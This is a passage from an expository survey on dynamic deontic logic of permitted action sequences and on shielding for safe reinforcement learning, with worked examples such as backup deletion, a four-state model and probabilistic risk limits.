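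Broersen and Ramírez Abarca add a "subjective" obligation, which compares actions across all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Across these situations, a bet on heads pays either 10 or nothing, so it no longer dominates not betting, and the bettor has no subjective obligation to gamble. In another puzzle, the bettor can only bet on heads or refrain, and refraining also pays 10. The original theory requires the bettor to refrain only if the coin shows tails, while the subjective version requires it whichever side is up, which is better advice for a bettor who cannot see the coin.

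An administrator who cannot find out whether a second copy of the backups exists is in the bettor's position. Deleting the backups may in fact be certain to end well, but the administrator should treat both outcomes as possible. Suppose instead that the administrator can check, and that nobody can remove the copy afterwards. Then "delete old backups" passes all four tests if the copy exists and fails all four if it does not. But if the colleague can still delete the copy after the check, finding it does not guarantee that deleting the old backups is safe, and the administrator also needs the colleague's agreement to keep the copy.

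## When an action consists of several steps

Many actions take several steps. To replace the backups on a full disk, for example, an administrator has to make room and then write the new backup. A way of performing such an action is a route through several states. We can call a route safe because it ends well, or because every step on it is acceptable. The box and diamond formulas depend only on how the route ends.

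### Meyer's law for sequences

Write α;β for "do α, then β". Meyer's 1988 system contains this law:

P(α;β) ↔ ⟨α⟩Pβ

It means that a sequence is permitted exactly when some way of doing α leads to a state where β is permitted. The derivation is short:

1. P(α;β) means that some way of doing α and then β ends in a safe state, or ⟨α;β⟩safe.
2. Each way of doing the sequence is a way of doing α followed by a way of doing β, so this is equivalent to ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩safe.
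3. ⟨β⟩safe is the definition of Pβ.

The matching law for prohibition is F(α;β) ↔ [α]Fβ.

The law for permission requires only that α can lead to the right kind of state. Ron van der Meyden objected that it therefore permits terrible sequences. If someone is permitted to open a door after killing the president, then they are permitted to kill the president and then open the door. In *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies*, Pucella and Weissman describe a version in which the killer goes to jail. A state with the murderer in jail seems good, so the law permits anyone to murder the president as long as they go to jail afterwards. In *To Do Something Else*, Ju and van Eijck add the milder case of someone who smokes in a room where smoking is forbidden and then leaves.

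The universal reading has the same problem. If every way of killing the president and then going to jail ends in a safe state, [α;β]safe is also true.

A defender of Meyer could answer that the violation from the killing persists, so the state after opening the door is not safe. This answer works if each norm has its own violation constant, because the constant for killing can stay true even when opening the door breaks no other norm. The rule-writer must then decide, for each norm, whether later conduct can clear the violation.

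Meyer also describes a refinement that compares an action's starting state with its end state. An action that leads from a safe state to a violation is a deterioration, and one that leads from a violation to a safe state is an improvement. If the status stays the same, the action is "deontically indifferent". Murder is a deterioration and going to jail is an improvement, but murder followed by jail starts and ends in a safe state, so the sequence counts as indifferent unless we classify each step separately.

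The opposite problem also arises, where one forbidden act makes everything after it forbidden. Anglberger (2008), in *Dynamic deontic logic and its paradoxes*, argues that Meyer's logic, together with its algebra of actions, implies Fα → [α]Fβ. In that algebra, "do α" covers every course that begins with α, so α is the same action as "α, or α then β". If we can substitute one for the other, a prohibition on α implies a prohibition on α;β, and the law for sequences then gives [α]Fβ.

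Meyer replies that his logic does not allow the substitution, because it matters when a violation occurs. The test for a violation comes after one step for α and after two for α;β, by which time the violation may be over. He would accept the inference from Fα to F(α;β) only on a very strict reading of "forbidden".

But many ordinary prohibitions are that strict. In Anglberger's example, if it is forbidden to take money from the rich, it is also forbidden to take it and then give it to the poor. We would like to accept this inference without concluding that everything the thief might do afterwards is forbidden. But Meyer's law makes F(α;β) equivalent to [α]Fβ, so anyone who accepts the law must accept both conclusions or neither.

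### Permitted steps and permitted routes

Van der Meyden, in *The Dynamic Logic of Permission*, avoids the problem by attaching permission to transitions instead of states. He had legal information systems in mind, which need to represent free choice permission as well as the mere lack of a prohibition. His approach has four parts:

1. Each transition is either permitted ("green") or not ("red").
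2. A route is green if every transition on it is green, so a single red step makes the whole route red.
3. **Perm(α)φ** means that some green route of α ends in a state where φ holds.
4. **FreePerm(α)φ** means that every route of α that ends in a state where φ holds is green.

Pucella and Weissman named the operators. In their example, Alice can get a file by downloading it from the network or by copying it from a disk. Downloading is red and copying is green. Perm(download ∪ copy)haveFile is true because copying is a permitted way to get the file. FreePerm(download ∪ copy)haveFile is false because downloading would also get her the file.

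The new law for sequences is:

Perm(α;β)φ ↔ Perm(α)Perm(β)φ

Under Meyer's law, α followed by β is permitted if α can lead to a state where β is permitted. The law here also requires that α can lead there by a green route. Killing the president is red, so no permitted route begins with it, whatever the killer does next. But opening the door afterwards is a separate transition, which may be green. Taking money from the rich therefore makes the whole Robin Hood sequence forbidden without making every later step forbidden.

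The law for the universal operator has two conditions:

FreePerm(α;β)φ ↔ FreePerm(α)⟨β⟩φ ∧ [α]FreePerm(β)φ

Every way of doing α that leaves φ reachable by β must be green, and so must every way of doing β that then reaches φ. If α cannot lead to φ, FreePerm(α)φ is vacuously true.

Pucella and Weissman extend the logic with operators that grant and revoke permission only for single transitions. Suppose a parent permits every transition from Alice being at school to Alice being at home. Alice may then cycle home or take a cab. She may not go to the docks, persuade strangers to buy her beer, stagger home and beat up her brother, although that route also starts at school and ends at home.

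Ju and van Eijck reach a similar result by marking states alone. They define an action as permitted if, in some way of performing it, *every* state after the starting one is acceptable. This rules out killing the president and then going to jail, if the state just after the killing is bad. Marking transitions allows more distinctions, because a step can be wrong even if it changes nothing. For example, the server may be in the same acceptable state before and after the administrator reads a colleague's private letters.

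### Three routes to a new backup

Suppose the action is "make room, then write a new backup", and that the owner forbids anyone to delete the last remaining backup. No second copy exists, and there are three routes:

- **Delete first:** delete the old backups, then write the new one. The deletion is red, but the route ends in a safe state because the server has a backup again.
- **Cache first:** empty the cache, then write the new backup in the free space. Both steps are green and the end is safe.
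- **Overwrite:** empty the cache, then write the new backup over the shared folder. The first step is green, the second is red, and the end is unsafe.

The table gives the verdicts for all three routes, then for the action without "overwrite", and finally for "delete first" alone.

| Test | All three routes | Delete first, cache first | Delete first only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some route ends safely: ⟨α⟩safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
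| Every route ends safely: [α]safe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Some route has only green steps: Perm(α)true | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every route has only green steps: FreePerm(α)true | No | No | No |

When all three routes are available, judging by ends gives the same results as judging by steps. Both existential tests succeed because of "cache first", and both universal tests fail because of "overwrite".

Without "overwrite", the two universal tests give different results. An administrator who relies on [α]safe may use either remaining route, including the one that deletes the last backup. The existential tests still give the same result. They would differ only if "delete first" were the only route, which would make the case like the president's.

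The last test uses FreePerm(α)true because FreePerm(α)safe would leave out any route that ends badly. If the only routes were "cache first" and "overwrite", FreePerm(α)safe would be true, since "cache first", the only route that ends safely, is green. A rule-writer who took this to mean that the administrator could choose either route would permit overwriting the shared folder.

The verdicts also depend on how finely the model divides an action into steps. If it represents "delete first" as a single transition, the deletion can't be marked separately, and someone has to choose one colour for the whole replacement.

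### Marking both states and steps

Marek Sergot and Robert Craven use models in which each state and each transition is either green or red. Meyer reports that they add a "green-green-green" constraint, under which a green transition from a green state always leads to a green state. Equivalently, any transition from a green state to a red one is red.

With this constraint, an agent that starts in a green state and takes only green steps always ends in a green state. Passing a step test therefore guarantees passing the corresponding end-state test. The reverse does not hold, as "delete first" shows. The constraint also allows a green step to lead to a green state from which every further step is red.

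The constraint is harder to accept where chance plays a part. Suppose the administrator follows the correct procedure, but the drive fails during the last step and the data is lost. The constraint makes that step red, even though the administrator did nothing different from usual. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions and States* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023) shows how to express such connections between states and transitions in the language for writing norms, instead of building them into every model, so a rule-writer could leave this constraint out.

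Without the constraint, a route of green steps can end in a red state, so a cautious rule-writer may want to require both green steps and a safe end. Nygren (2019) argues in *Varieties of permission in dynamic deontic logic* that there are useful concepts of permission that neither an account based on outcomes nor one based on executions can capture. A permission with both requirements is a simple candidate for such a concept. Its existential form is Perm(α)safe, and its universal form is FreePerm(α)true ∧ [α]safe.

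### When acceptable steps make an unacceptable sequence

In a chapter of *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023), Fengkui Ju and Karl Nygren question whether the status of a sequence of actions, as permitted or forbidden, always follows from the status of its steps. Drinking and then driving is commonly forbidden, but driving and then drinking is not. In another of their examples, taken from Bales and Benn, Kwame may give each of his twin daughters any amount of pocket money up to £10. He gives one £1 and the other £10. Either gift would be acceptable by itself, but the two together are unfair.

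Marked transitions can handle both examples if the states contain enough information. Driving can be red when the driver starts out drunk and green when the driver is sober. The second gift can be red if the state records what the first daughter received. But the states must then include every part of the past that a rule might refer to.

Ju and Nygren instead relate each past route to its legal and illegal continuations. They write P(α | β) for permission to do β after α. This permission holds if, after every way of doing α, every way of doing β is a legal continuation. It is therefore a universal permission, and they leave the existential version for later work.

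They also work out conditions under which the status of the steps does settle that of the sequence. For permission, there are three:

- The first part of a legal route is legal.
- Once an agent has completed the first part of a legal route, the rest is a legal continuation.
- If a route is legal and another is a legal continuation of it, the two together form a legal route.

If all three conditions hold, and β is possible after every way of doing α, then α;β is permitted exactly when α is permitted and β is permitted after α. Van der Meyden's green routes meet all three. In Kwame's case, the third condition fails if each gift is legal when he makes it and only the pair is wrong. We can keep the condition by saying that giving £10 is illegal once he has given £1, but then a gift's legality depends on what he did earlier.

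A third example, from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, is harder to treat in this way. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve is penalized only if she takes infinitely many of them. There is no single piece she should have refused, so there is no step to mark as red. Ju and Nygren's logic also cannot represent her taking all the pieces one by one, because its routes are finite.

### Sequences broken off midway

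An agent might also start a sequence and not finish it. In *Completely and partially executable sequences of actions in deontic context*, Kulicki and Trypuz (2015) derive the status of a multi-step action from the status of each step, and formally study executions that fail.

The end-state formulas are unreliable here because they cover only completed performances. If "delete first" is the only route and the backup program never works once the old backups are gone, nobody can complete the sequence. The formula [α;β]safe is then vacuously true, even though attempting the sequence leaves the server with no backup.

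The formula should require [α]⟨β⟩true, which means that β is possible after every way of doing α. The usual repair for impossible actions requires only that the sequence have at least one possible performance. The program might then work after some deletions and fail after others, and the formula would not account for the failures. Ju and Nygren also need [α]⟨β⟩true to infer that the first part of a permitted sequence is permitted.

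Even this does not protect against a power cut between the two steps. If the power fails then, "delete first" leaves no backup, and "cache first" leaves only an empty cache. The green-green-green constraint does protect against this, because an agent that starts in a green state and takes only green steps is in a green state after each one. It can therefore stop after any step without leaving a violation.

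### Which account suits which purpose

Judging an action by its end state makes sense when the intermediate states do not matter and somebody can ensure that the agent finishes. A bank transfer takes money out of one account before adding it to another, so for a moment the books do not balance. This is acceptable because the bank's system can undo a transfer that fails halfway. A rule that prohibited every unbalanced state would prohibit the first step and so make transfers impossible.

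Marking steps works better for rules that forbid an act whatever happens next, which include most criminal laws and the owner's rule about the last backup. It also suits agents that others may interrupt. Marking states as well is useful when the owner has requirements for the server's condition in addition to rules for the administrator's conduct, because either can be met without the other when chance affects the outcome.

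Rules about totals, fairness or the order of events depend on what the agent has already done. If the owner lets the administrator delete any one of three backups but not all three, no deletion is wrong by itself. The administrator can follow this rule only if the server's state shows which backups are left or somebody keeps a record of the deletions.

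## Safe exploration and shields in reinforcement learning

Replacing a backup takes two steps, but a program that drives a car or fills a water tank keeps acting for as long as it runs. Such a program is safe only if every state it passes through is safe, not just the final one.

Engineers often train such programs by *reinforcement learning*. At each step the program, called the agent, observes the state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent tries to learn one that collects as much reward as possible over time. At first the agent has no information about what its actions do, so it has to try them, which is called *exploration*.

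Exploration is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the guarantees for most exploration algorithms assume an agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash while learning, because it cannot return to flight after a crash.

A *shield* protects the agent from the first step, before it has learned anything. It is a component that applies one rule at every step:

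**The shield allows an action if, whatever the environment does next, the agent still has some way of staying safe from then on.**

The rule is existential about the agent's later choices and universal about the environment, so it resembles the some–every test from the disk example, but it applies to continuations of any length.

### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced shields to reinforcement learning, adapting an earlier method for enforcing safety rules on running systems. They treat safety as a game between the agent and the environment, which the agent wins if it never leaves the safe states. The *winning region*, W, contains the states from which the agent can be sure of winning. Assuming that the agent can always do something, even if only wait, a simplified version of the construction is:

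1. Put all safe states in W.
2. Delete a state from W if every action available there has at least one possible successor outside W.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to delete.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly the actions whose possible successors are all in W.

In the notation used earlier, a state stays in W if it is safe and [α]W is true there for some available action α. The action must be available because [α]W is vacuously true when α is impossible, so an impossible action could otherwise keep a safe state in W.

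Consider a system with four states, s₀, s₁, d and a crash, where only the crash is a violation state:

- In s₀, action a leads to s₁ and action b leads to d.
- In s₁, action c leads to s₀. Action e leads to s₀ or d, and the agent does not control which.
- In d, the only action leads to the crash.

W starts as {s₀, s₁, d}. The first pass deletes d, whose only action leads outside W. It keeps s₀ because of a, and s₁ because of c. The second pass deletes nothing, so the final W is {s₀, s₁}. The shield allows a in s₀ and c in s₁. It blocks b, which leads to d, and e, which might lead to d.

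Nothing has gone wrong yet in d, but a crash is now unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The table compares the shield with three other tests.

| Test | a | b | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next state is certain to be safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some later choices could keep the agent safe, with luck | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
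| Some later choices are certain to keep the agent safe (the shield) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| All later choices are certain to keep the agent safe | No | No | No | No |

The first test applies universal permission to a single step. It permits everything here, because d is not a violation state. Looking further ahead helps only if the agent looks far enough. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) criticises an earlier method for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead, which means it cannot guarantee safety indefinitely.

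Since the agent could still choose b or e after a or c, even a and c fail the last test, and an agent limited to actions that pass it could not act at all.

### Why the shield works

A compliant policy is one that only ever picks actions the shield allows. If the agent starts in W, every compliant policy is safe:

1. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, because the procedure would otherwise have deleted the state.
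2. Every possible successor of an allowed action is in W.
3. So after one step the agent is still in W and again has an allowed action, and the same is true after every later step.
4. W contains only safe states, so the agent never reaches a violation state.

The proof holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, even if it chooses at random or pursues reward recklessly. Repeating an existential test at every step therefore gives a universal guarantee.

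The shield is also the most permissive one possible. To see this, consider a state that the procedure deleted:

1. At the time of deletion, every available action had a possible successor that was either a violation state or a state deleted earlier.
2. So whatever the agent does, the environment may move it to one of those.
3. If the new state is one deleted earlier, the same argument applies there.
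4. There are only finitely many deleted states, so the environment can eventually force a violation.

Any action that the shield blocks in W could lead to at least one such state. A shield that allowed the action would risk reaching that state, so no safe shield allows more actions than this one.

Brorholt and colleagues note that the most permissive shield is unique and allows an action exactly when at least one safe shield does. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) states that if a shield may allow a small probability of violation, there are generally many maximal shields instead of one.

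### A correct model

The guarantee depends on the model including every successor an action can really have. If the designer forgot that e can lead to d, the procedure would allow e. Listing successors that never occur is less serious, since it can only make the shield stricter.

The shield's model can be much simpler than the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres. The shield's model needs these limits but not the tank's energy use, which the agent learns about by itself.

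If the real tank breaks the limits, the guarantee no longer applies. The construction counts this as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in all of these, and usually learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded car never crashed.

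### A check that never lapses

The proof also requires the shield to act at every step. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that it must stay on after the agent finishes learning. One of their designs replaces each unsafe choice with a safe action. If the agent then receives the reward for the replacement, it has no reason to stop making the unsafe choice. Punishing the unsafe choice discourages it but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids it.

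Carr, Junges and colleagues measured what happens when the shield is removed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). They trained agents on six simulated tasks, such as reaching an exit while avoiding a faster robot. Some agents lost the shield suddenly after 1,000 episodes, and others lost it gradually, as the probability of applying it fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations for each task over 5,000 episodes, using one learning algorithm. An episode can contain at most one violation.

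| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Gradually removing the shield taught the agents to imitate it quite well. That may be good enough if a violation is unfortunate, but not if a single one would be a disaster.

A single check is weaker still. Suppose a supervisor inspects the agent's first action in s₀ and then leaves. Action a passes the shield's test because a safe continuation exists, but the agent may instead choose e in s₁ and crash. A supervisor who knows nothing about the agent's later choices needs the universal test over continuations, which a fails.

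There are two ways to make a single check sufficient. If the supervisor knows the agent's policy, it need only check the continuations that this policy can produce, much as an actualist asks what Professor Procrastinate would do. The supervisor can also disable b and e before leaving, which makes every remaining continuation safe but amounts to building the shield into the machine.

### A way back

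A rover that has driven into a crater may be undamaged but unable to climb out. A shield that guards only against crashes would let it drive in. Moldovan and Abbeel's stricter requirement is that the agent be able to return home.

They imagine that somebody calls off the exploration at a random time T. An exploring policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy that would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ:

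there is a return policy π′ such that Pr(explore until T, then follow π′, and reach home) ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment. Like the shield, the definition is existential about the agent's later actions, but a single return policy has to work for all the environments the agent considers possible.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why with two equally likely maps, each with a different exit that leads home. A way home exists on both maps, but the agent does not know which exit to take, just as the bettor does not know how the coin has landed.

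Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but it rejects some safe policies.

They tested the method in a simulation of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured how much 15,000 steps of exploration reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map:

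| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. That result comes from a single stretch of terrain, but safe exploration also uncovered more of the map in randomly generated grid worlds. Requiring an agent to keep a way back can therefore improve exploration, at least where traps are common.

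*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies a similar requirement when the agent does not know in advance which actions are safe. The agent starts with a small set of actions known to be safe and extends it, trying only actions it has already established to be safe. The method needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's, but it assumes that each action has one possible result.

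### Backup policies

Computing W means considering every state in the model. A cheaper approach is to write one cautious *backup policy* in advance, such as braking to a halt. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy is certain to keep the agent safe from there. Brorholt and colleagues describe the resulting method, called model-predictive shielding:

1. Simulate the action that the agent has chosen.
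2. If it leads to a recoverable state, perform it.
3. Otherwise, follow the backup policy for this step.

The shield allows an action if *some* safe continuation exists, while this method requires the backup policy's particular continuation to be safe. It therefore never allows more than the most permissive shield, and with a poor backup policy it can allow much less. In the four-state example, if the backup policy picks a in s₀ and e in s₁, neither state is recoverable, although c is safe in s₁.

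Brorholt and colleagues point out that the method also assumes a deterministic environment, in which each action has only one possible result in a given state. A single simulation of e might end in s₀ and so miss the danger of d.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

So far the agent has always known which state it is in. Suppose it cannot tell s₀ from s₁ and has two buttons. The left button performs a in s₀ and e in s₁. The right button performs b in s₀ and c in s₁. Both states are in W and each has a safe button, but neither button is safe in both states, so an agent that might be in either has no choice that is sure to be safe.

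Carr and colleagues deal with this by applying the shield to the *belief support*, the set of all states the agent might be in, given what it has done and seen. A belief support is winning if some policy based on what the agent knows is certain to succeed from every state in it. The shield allows an action only if every belief support that might result is winning.

In the example, an agent that knows it started in s₀ can press left, then right, and keep alternating. Its belief support always contains a single state, so it knows which button is safe. An agent that has lost track of its state needs more information before it can act. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, the agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving, which reduces the number of places where its pursuer might be. At one point the shield blocked two directions, and the agent scanned.

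Tracking the belief support is not enough without the shield. An agent that knows exactly where it is can still step off a cliff, because the belief support covers only where past actions may have led, and not where the next one could lead.

The shield needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the only goal is to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never occur. But Carr and colleagues also wanted their agents to avoid dead ends, from which they could no longer reach a target. That requires an exact list of possible transitions, because a transition that never occurs could make a dead end appear to lead to the target.

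The shields took a few minutes to compute and helped the agents learn, though more in some tasks than in others. In a maze full of traps, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. In the task with the faster robot, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the exit only from about 1 to 8 per cent, since a shield keeps the agent safe but does not guide it to its goal.

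### Several agents

When several agents act together, each is part of the others' environment. A shield that must work whatever the environment does may therefore have to guard against terrible behaviour by the other agents.

Brorholt and colleagues illustrate this with a line of ten cars. A random process drives the front car, and an agent controls each of the other nine, choosing every second whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The distance between neighbouring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A car in the middle cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and bring it to a halt. It could then no longer control its distance to the car in front.

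The solution is to build the shields in order, starting from the back. The last car's shield guarantees that the car will not hit the one in front. The next shield can rely on this guarantee and add its own, and so on up the line. Each shield relies only on guarantees already established, which avoids circular reasoning. These guarantees are like the older factory's promise to dump no more than 40 grams, except that the shields enforce them.

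Separate shields also take far less time to compute. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a single joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they cut the maximum distance to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For ten cars and the original maximum distance, they computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for every agent.

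They then compared shielded agents with unshielded agents trained by MAPPO, a standard multi-agent method, with a large penalty for each step in an unsafe state. They ran each experiment ten times. The shielded agents had no violations in the tests, and their cost, which measures the distances between cars, fell as low as 26,435. The unshielded agents often had costs above 100,000, mainly because of penalties, and still committed a significant number of violations after training.

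But the best unshielded policy had a cost of only 16,854. Its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. A shield rules out such policies, so safety can reduce performance somewhat.

It did not do so in a second experiment, with ten connected chemical production units whose tanks must not overflow. The best shielded agents had a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded ones.

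### Shields without a full model

Most real systems have no complete model. *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) describes a shield that doesn't need one. The designer lists actions that are unsafe or cannot be part of the best policy, and the shield replaces any listed action the agent chooses with another.

In one test, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Once the pole has tilted more than 3 degrees, the list forbids pushing the cart in the direction opposite to the fall. With this shield the agent learned the task in 200 episodes, while an unshielded agent had not learned it after 500. In a driving simulation, a rule against steering towards the nearer edge of the road let the agent learn in 40 episodes. The gain was smaller in the video game FlappyBird, where the agent took 1,550 episodes with a shield and 1,750 without one.

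These results are mainly about the speed of learning. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their shield guarantees safety for only one step and cannot help if an earlier action, such as turning a car too late, has made failure inevitable. In the four-state example, their shield would protect the agent only if the designer had listed b and e. The main purpose of computing W is to find such actions. The method also works only in deterministic environments.

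Their experiments show how much depends on the model. They compared their shield with one that simulates the agent's future, and in the driving task the simulations kept finding safe continuations even when the car was dangerously close to the edge.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that few researchers use shields because they require modelling and because convenient software is lacking. Their library, TempestPy, computes a shield from a model and adds it to standard training programs. It rates each action by the probability of a violation if the agent afterwards follows the *best* policy, which preserves the existential part of the rule. For a worst-case guarantee, the designer can replace the model's random outcomes with an opponent's choices. If no action in a state meets the required standard, the shield that filters choices in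 advance allows the least risky ones.

The designer may also know the probabilities only within limits. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a condition for this case, called non-blocking. The shield must allow at least one action in every situation the agent reaches, however the environment behaves within those limits. This condition extends the first two steps of the safety proof to an uncertain model.

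If there is no reliable model, the agent can build one as it goes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model from the agent's experience and keeps updating the shield as new data arrive. But the agent must also collect data beyond the actions that the current shield allows, which forces a trade-off between safety and exploration. It may never discover that a blocked action was safe unless it tries it, and trying it means giving up the shield's protection for that step. The trade-off is easier where the agent can learn about an action without performing it, as Moldovan and Abbeel's rover does by measuring a slope from a distance before driving down it.

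## When safety is a probability and not a certainty

A shield that requires certainty blocks every action that might lead to a violation, however unlikely, and in some environments this leaves the agent with almost no permitted actions. The usual alternative is to limit risk, for example by requiring that the probability of ever reaching a violation state be at most 0.1. Such a limit accounts for the odds, which Horty's gambling example left out. But repeating an existential test at every step no longer guarantees that the agent stays within the limit.

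### Two steps that pass and a sequence that fails

Consider a new example with two steps. To fail is to enter a violation state, which ends the task.

- In s₀, action a fails with probability 0.05 and action b never fails. If the agent does not fail, it moves to s₁.
- In s₁, action c never fails and action d fails with probability 0.08. The task then ends.

There are four courses of action:

| Course | Probability of failing |
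|---|---|
| b, then c | 0 |
| a, then c | 0.05 |
| b, then d | 0.08 |
| a, then d | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.126 |

Suppose a shield allows an action if some continuation from the current state keeps the risk within 0.1. In s₀ it allows b, and it allows a because the agent could then choose c. In s₁ it allows c, and it allows d because 0.08 is less than 0.1. An agent can therefore choose a and then d, passing the test at both steps, and still run a total risk of 0.126.

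The test goes wrong in s₁ because it does not count the risk that the agent has already taken. This problem does not arise when safety must be certain, because an allowed action then adds no risk for later steps to make up for. When the limit is above zero, the total risk can exceed it by more with every step. If the agent could choose d ten times in a row, with a harmless alternative each time, every choice would pass the test, but the agent would fail with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent.

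The limit applies to the whole task, so the 0.05 chance of failing at a still counts once an agent has reached s₁, even though that agent no longer faces that danger. If 1,000 agents set out to take a and then d, we should expect about 50 to fail at the first step and 76 at the second.

### No single most permissive rule

The designer can repair the shield by removing one action, and there are two ways to do so:

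1. Allow a and b in s₀, but only c in s₁. The worst compliant policy has a risk of 0.05.
2. Allow only b in s₀, but c and d in s₁. The worst compliant policy has a risk of 0.08.

Every policy that complies with either rule set is safe. Neither rule set can be extended, because adding its one missing action would again allow a followed by d. Neither contains the other, and a rule set that contained both would allow all four actions. So there is no single most permissive rule set, although there is one when safety must be certain.

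These rules depend only on the current state. A rule that also depends on the first action can do better by allowing both a and b in s₀, and d only after b. This permits all three safe courses in the table and excludes the unsafe one.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, by Heck, Macák and colleagues, proves that memory does not solve the problem in general. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield, even one with a complete record of the past, can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy alone.

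In their example, the limit on risk is 0.5, and a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, which is certain to cause a failure. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room has a risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. If the agent arrives in the first room and chooses the fatal action, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the agent would have done in the second room, which can't be determined from the first.

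The two-step example has the same problem if the agent can choose at random. Suppose it picks a or b with equal probability. If it then takes d after a and c after b, its risk is 0.063. If it takes c after a and d after b, its risk is 0.065. Both policies are safe, but taking d in both cases raises the risk to 0.103. The rule that allows d only after b is still safe, but it now blocks the first policy, which is also safe.

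This matters less to somebody who wants one good policy and doesn't need to leave the agent any freedom. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, the agent looks for the best policy among those that satisfy a given safety constraint. The method is meant to handle larger problems than methods based on linear programming can.

### Blocking as little as possible

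If several rule sets are maximal, somebody has to choose between them. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, let the designer make this choice by putting a price on each action. Their method has three parts:

1. A *multi-strategy* gives each state a non-empty set of allowed actions.
2. A multi-strategy is *sound* if every compliant policy meets the requirement, whatever the environment does.
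3. Each blocked action incurs a penalty, and the best multi-strategy is the sound one with the lowest total.

In the two-step example, if the penalty is 2 for blocking a and 1 for blocking d, the method picks the first rule set, which blocks d. If the designer swaps the penalties, it picks the second. The designer can add up penalties over all states, or weight them by how likely the agent is to reach the state where the rule blocks the action.

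A multi-strategy can also choose the allowed set at random, which sometimes reduces the penalty. Suppose the rule always allows a and b in s₀, always allows c in s₁, and allows d in s₁ only 65 per cent of the time. The worst an agent can do is to take a, and then d whenever the rule allows it:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.65 × 0.08 = 0.0994

This is just within the limit. If the penalty for each blocked action is 1, the expected penalty is 0.35, compared with 1 under either fixed rule set.

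A drawback of random rules is that there may be no best one. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or leave, and the requirement is that it eventually leave. A rule that blocks staying with some small probability at each step is enough, since the agent will then have to leave sooner or later. Any probability above zero works, so the designer can always reduce the penalty by choosing a smaller one. But at zero the agent could stay forever. There is always a best fixed rule, because there are only finitely many.

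Finding a good multi-strategy is much harder than computing a shield for certain safety. Dräger and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a sound multi-strategy exists with a penalty below a given amount. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Risky actions use up the risk limit much as items use up the weight limit. For fixed rules the problem is in NP, so a computer can check a proposed solution efficiently. For random rules they show only that it is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps not in a reasonable time. Improving this result would require progress on a long-standing open problem about sums of square roots.

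In practice, each action in each state gets a variable that is 1 if the rule allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. Standard optimisation software then finds a series of sound rules, each more permissive than the last. A designer who runs out of time can stop early and still have a safe rule, though it may be stricter than necessary.

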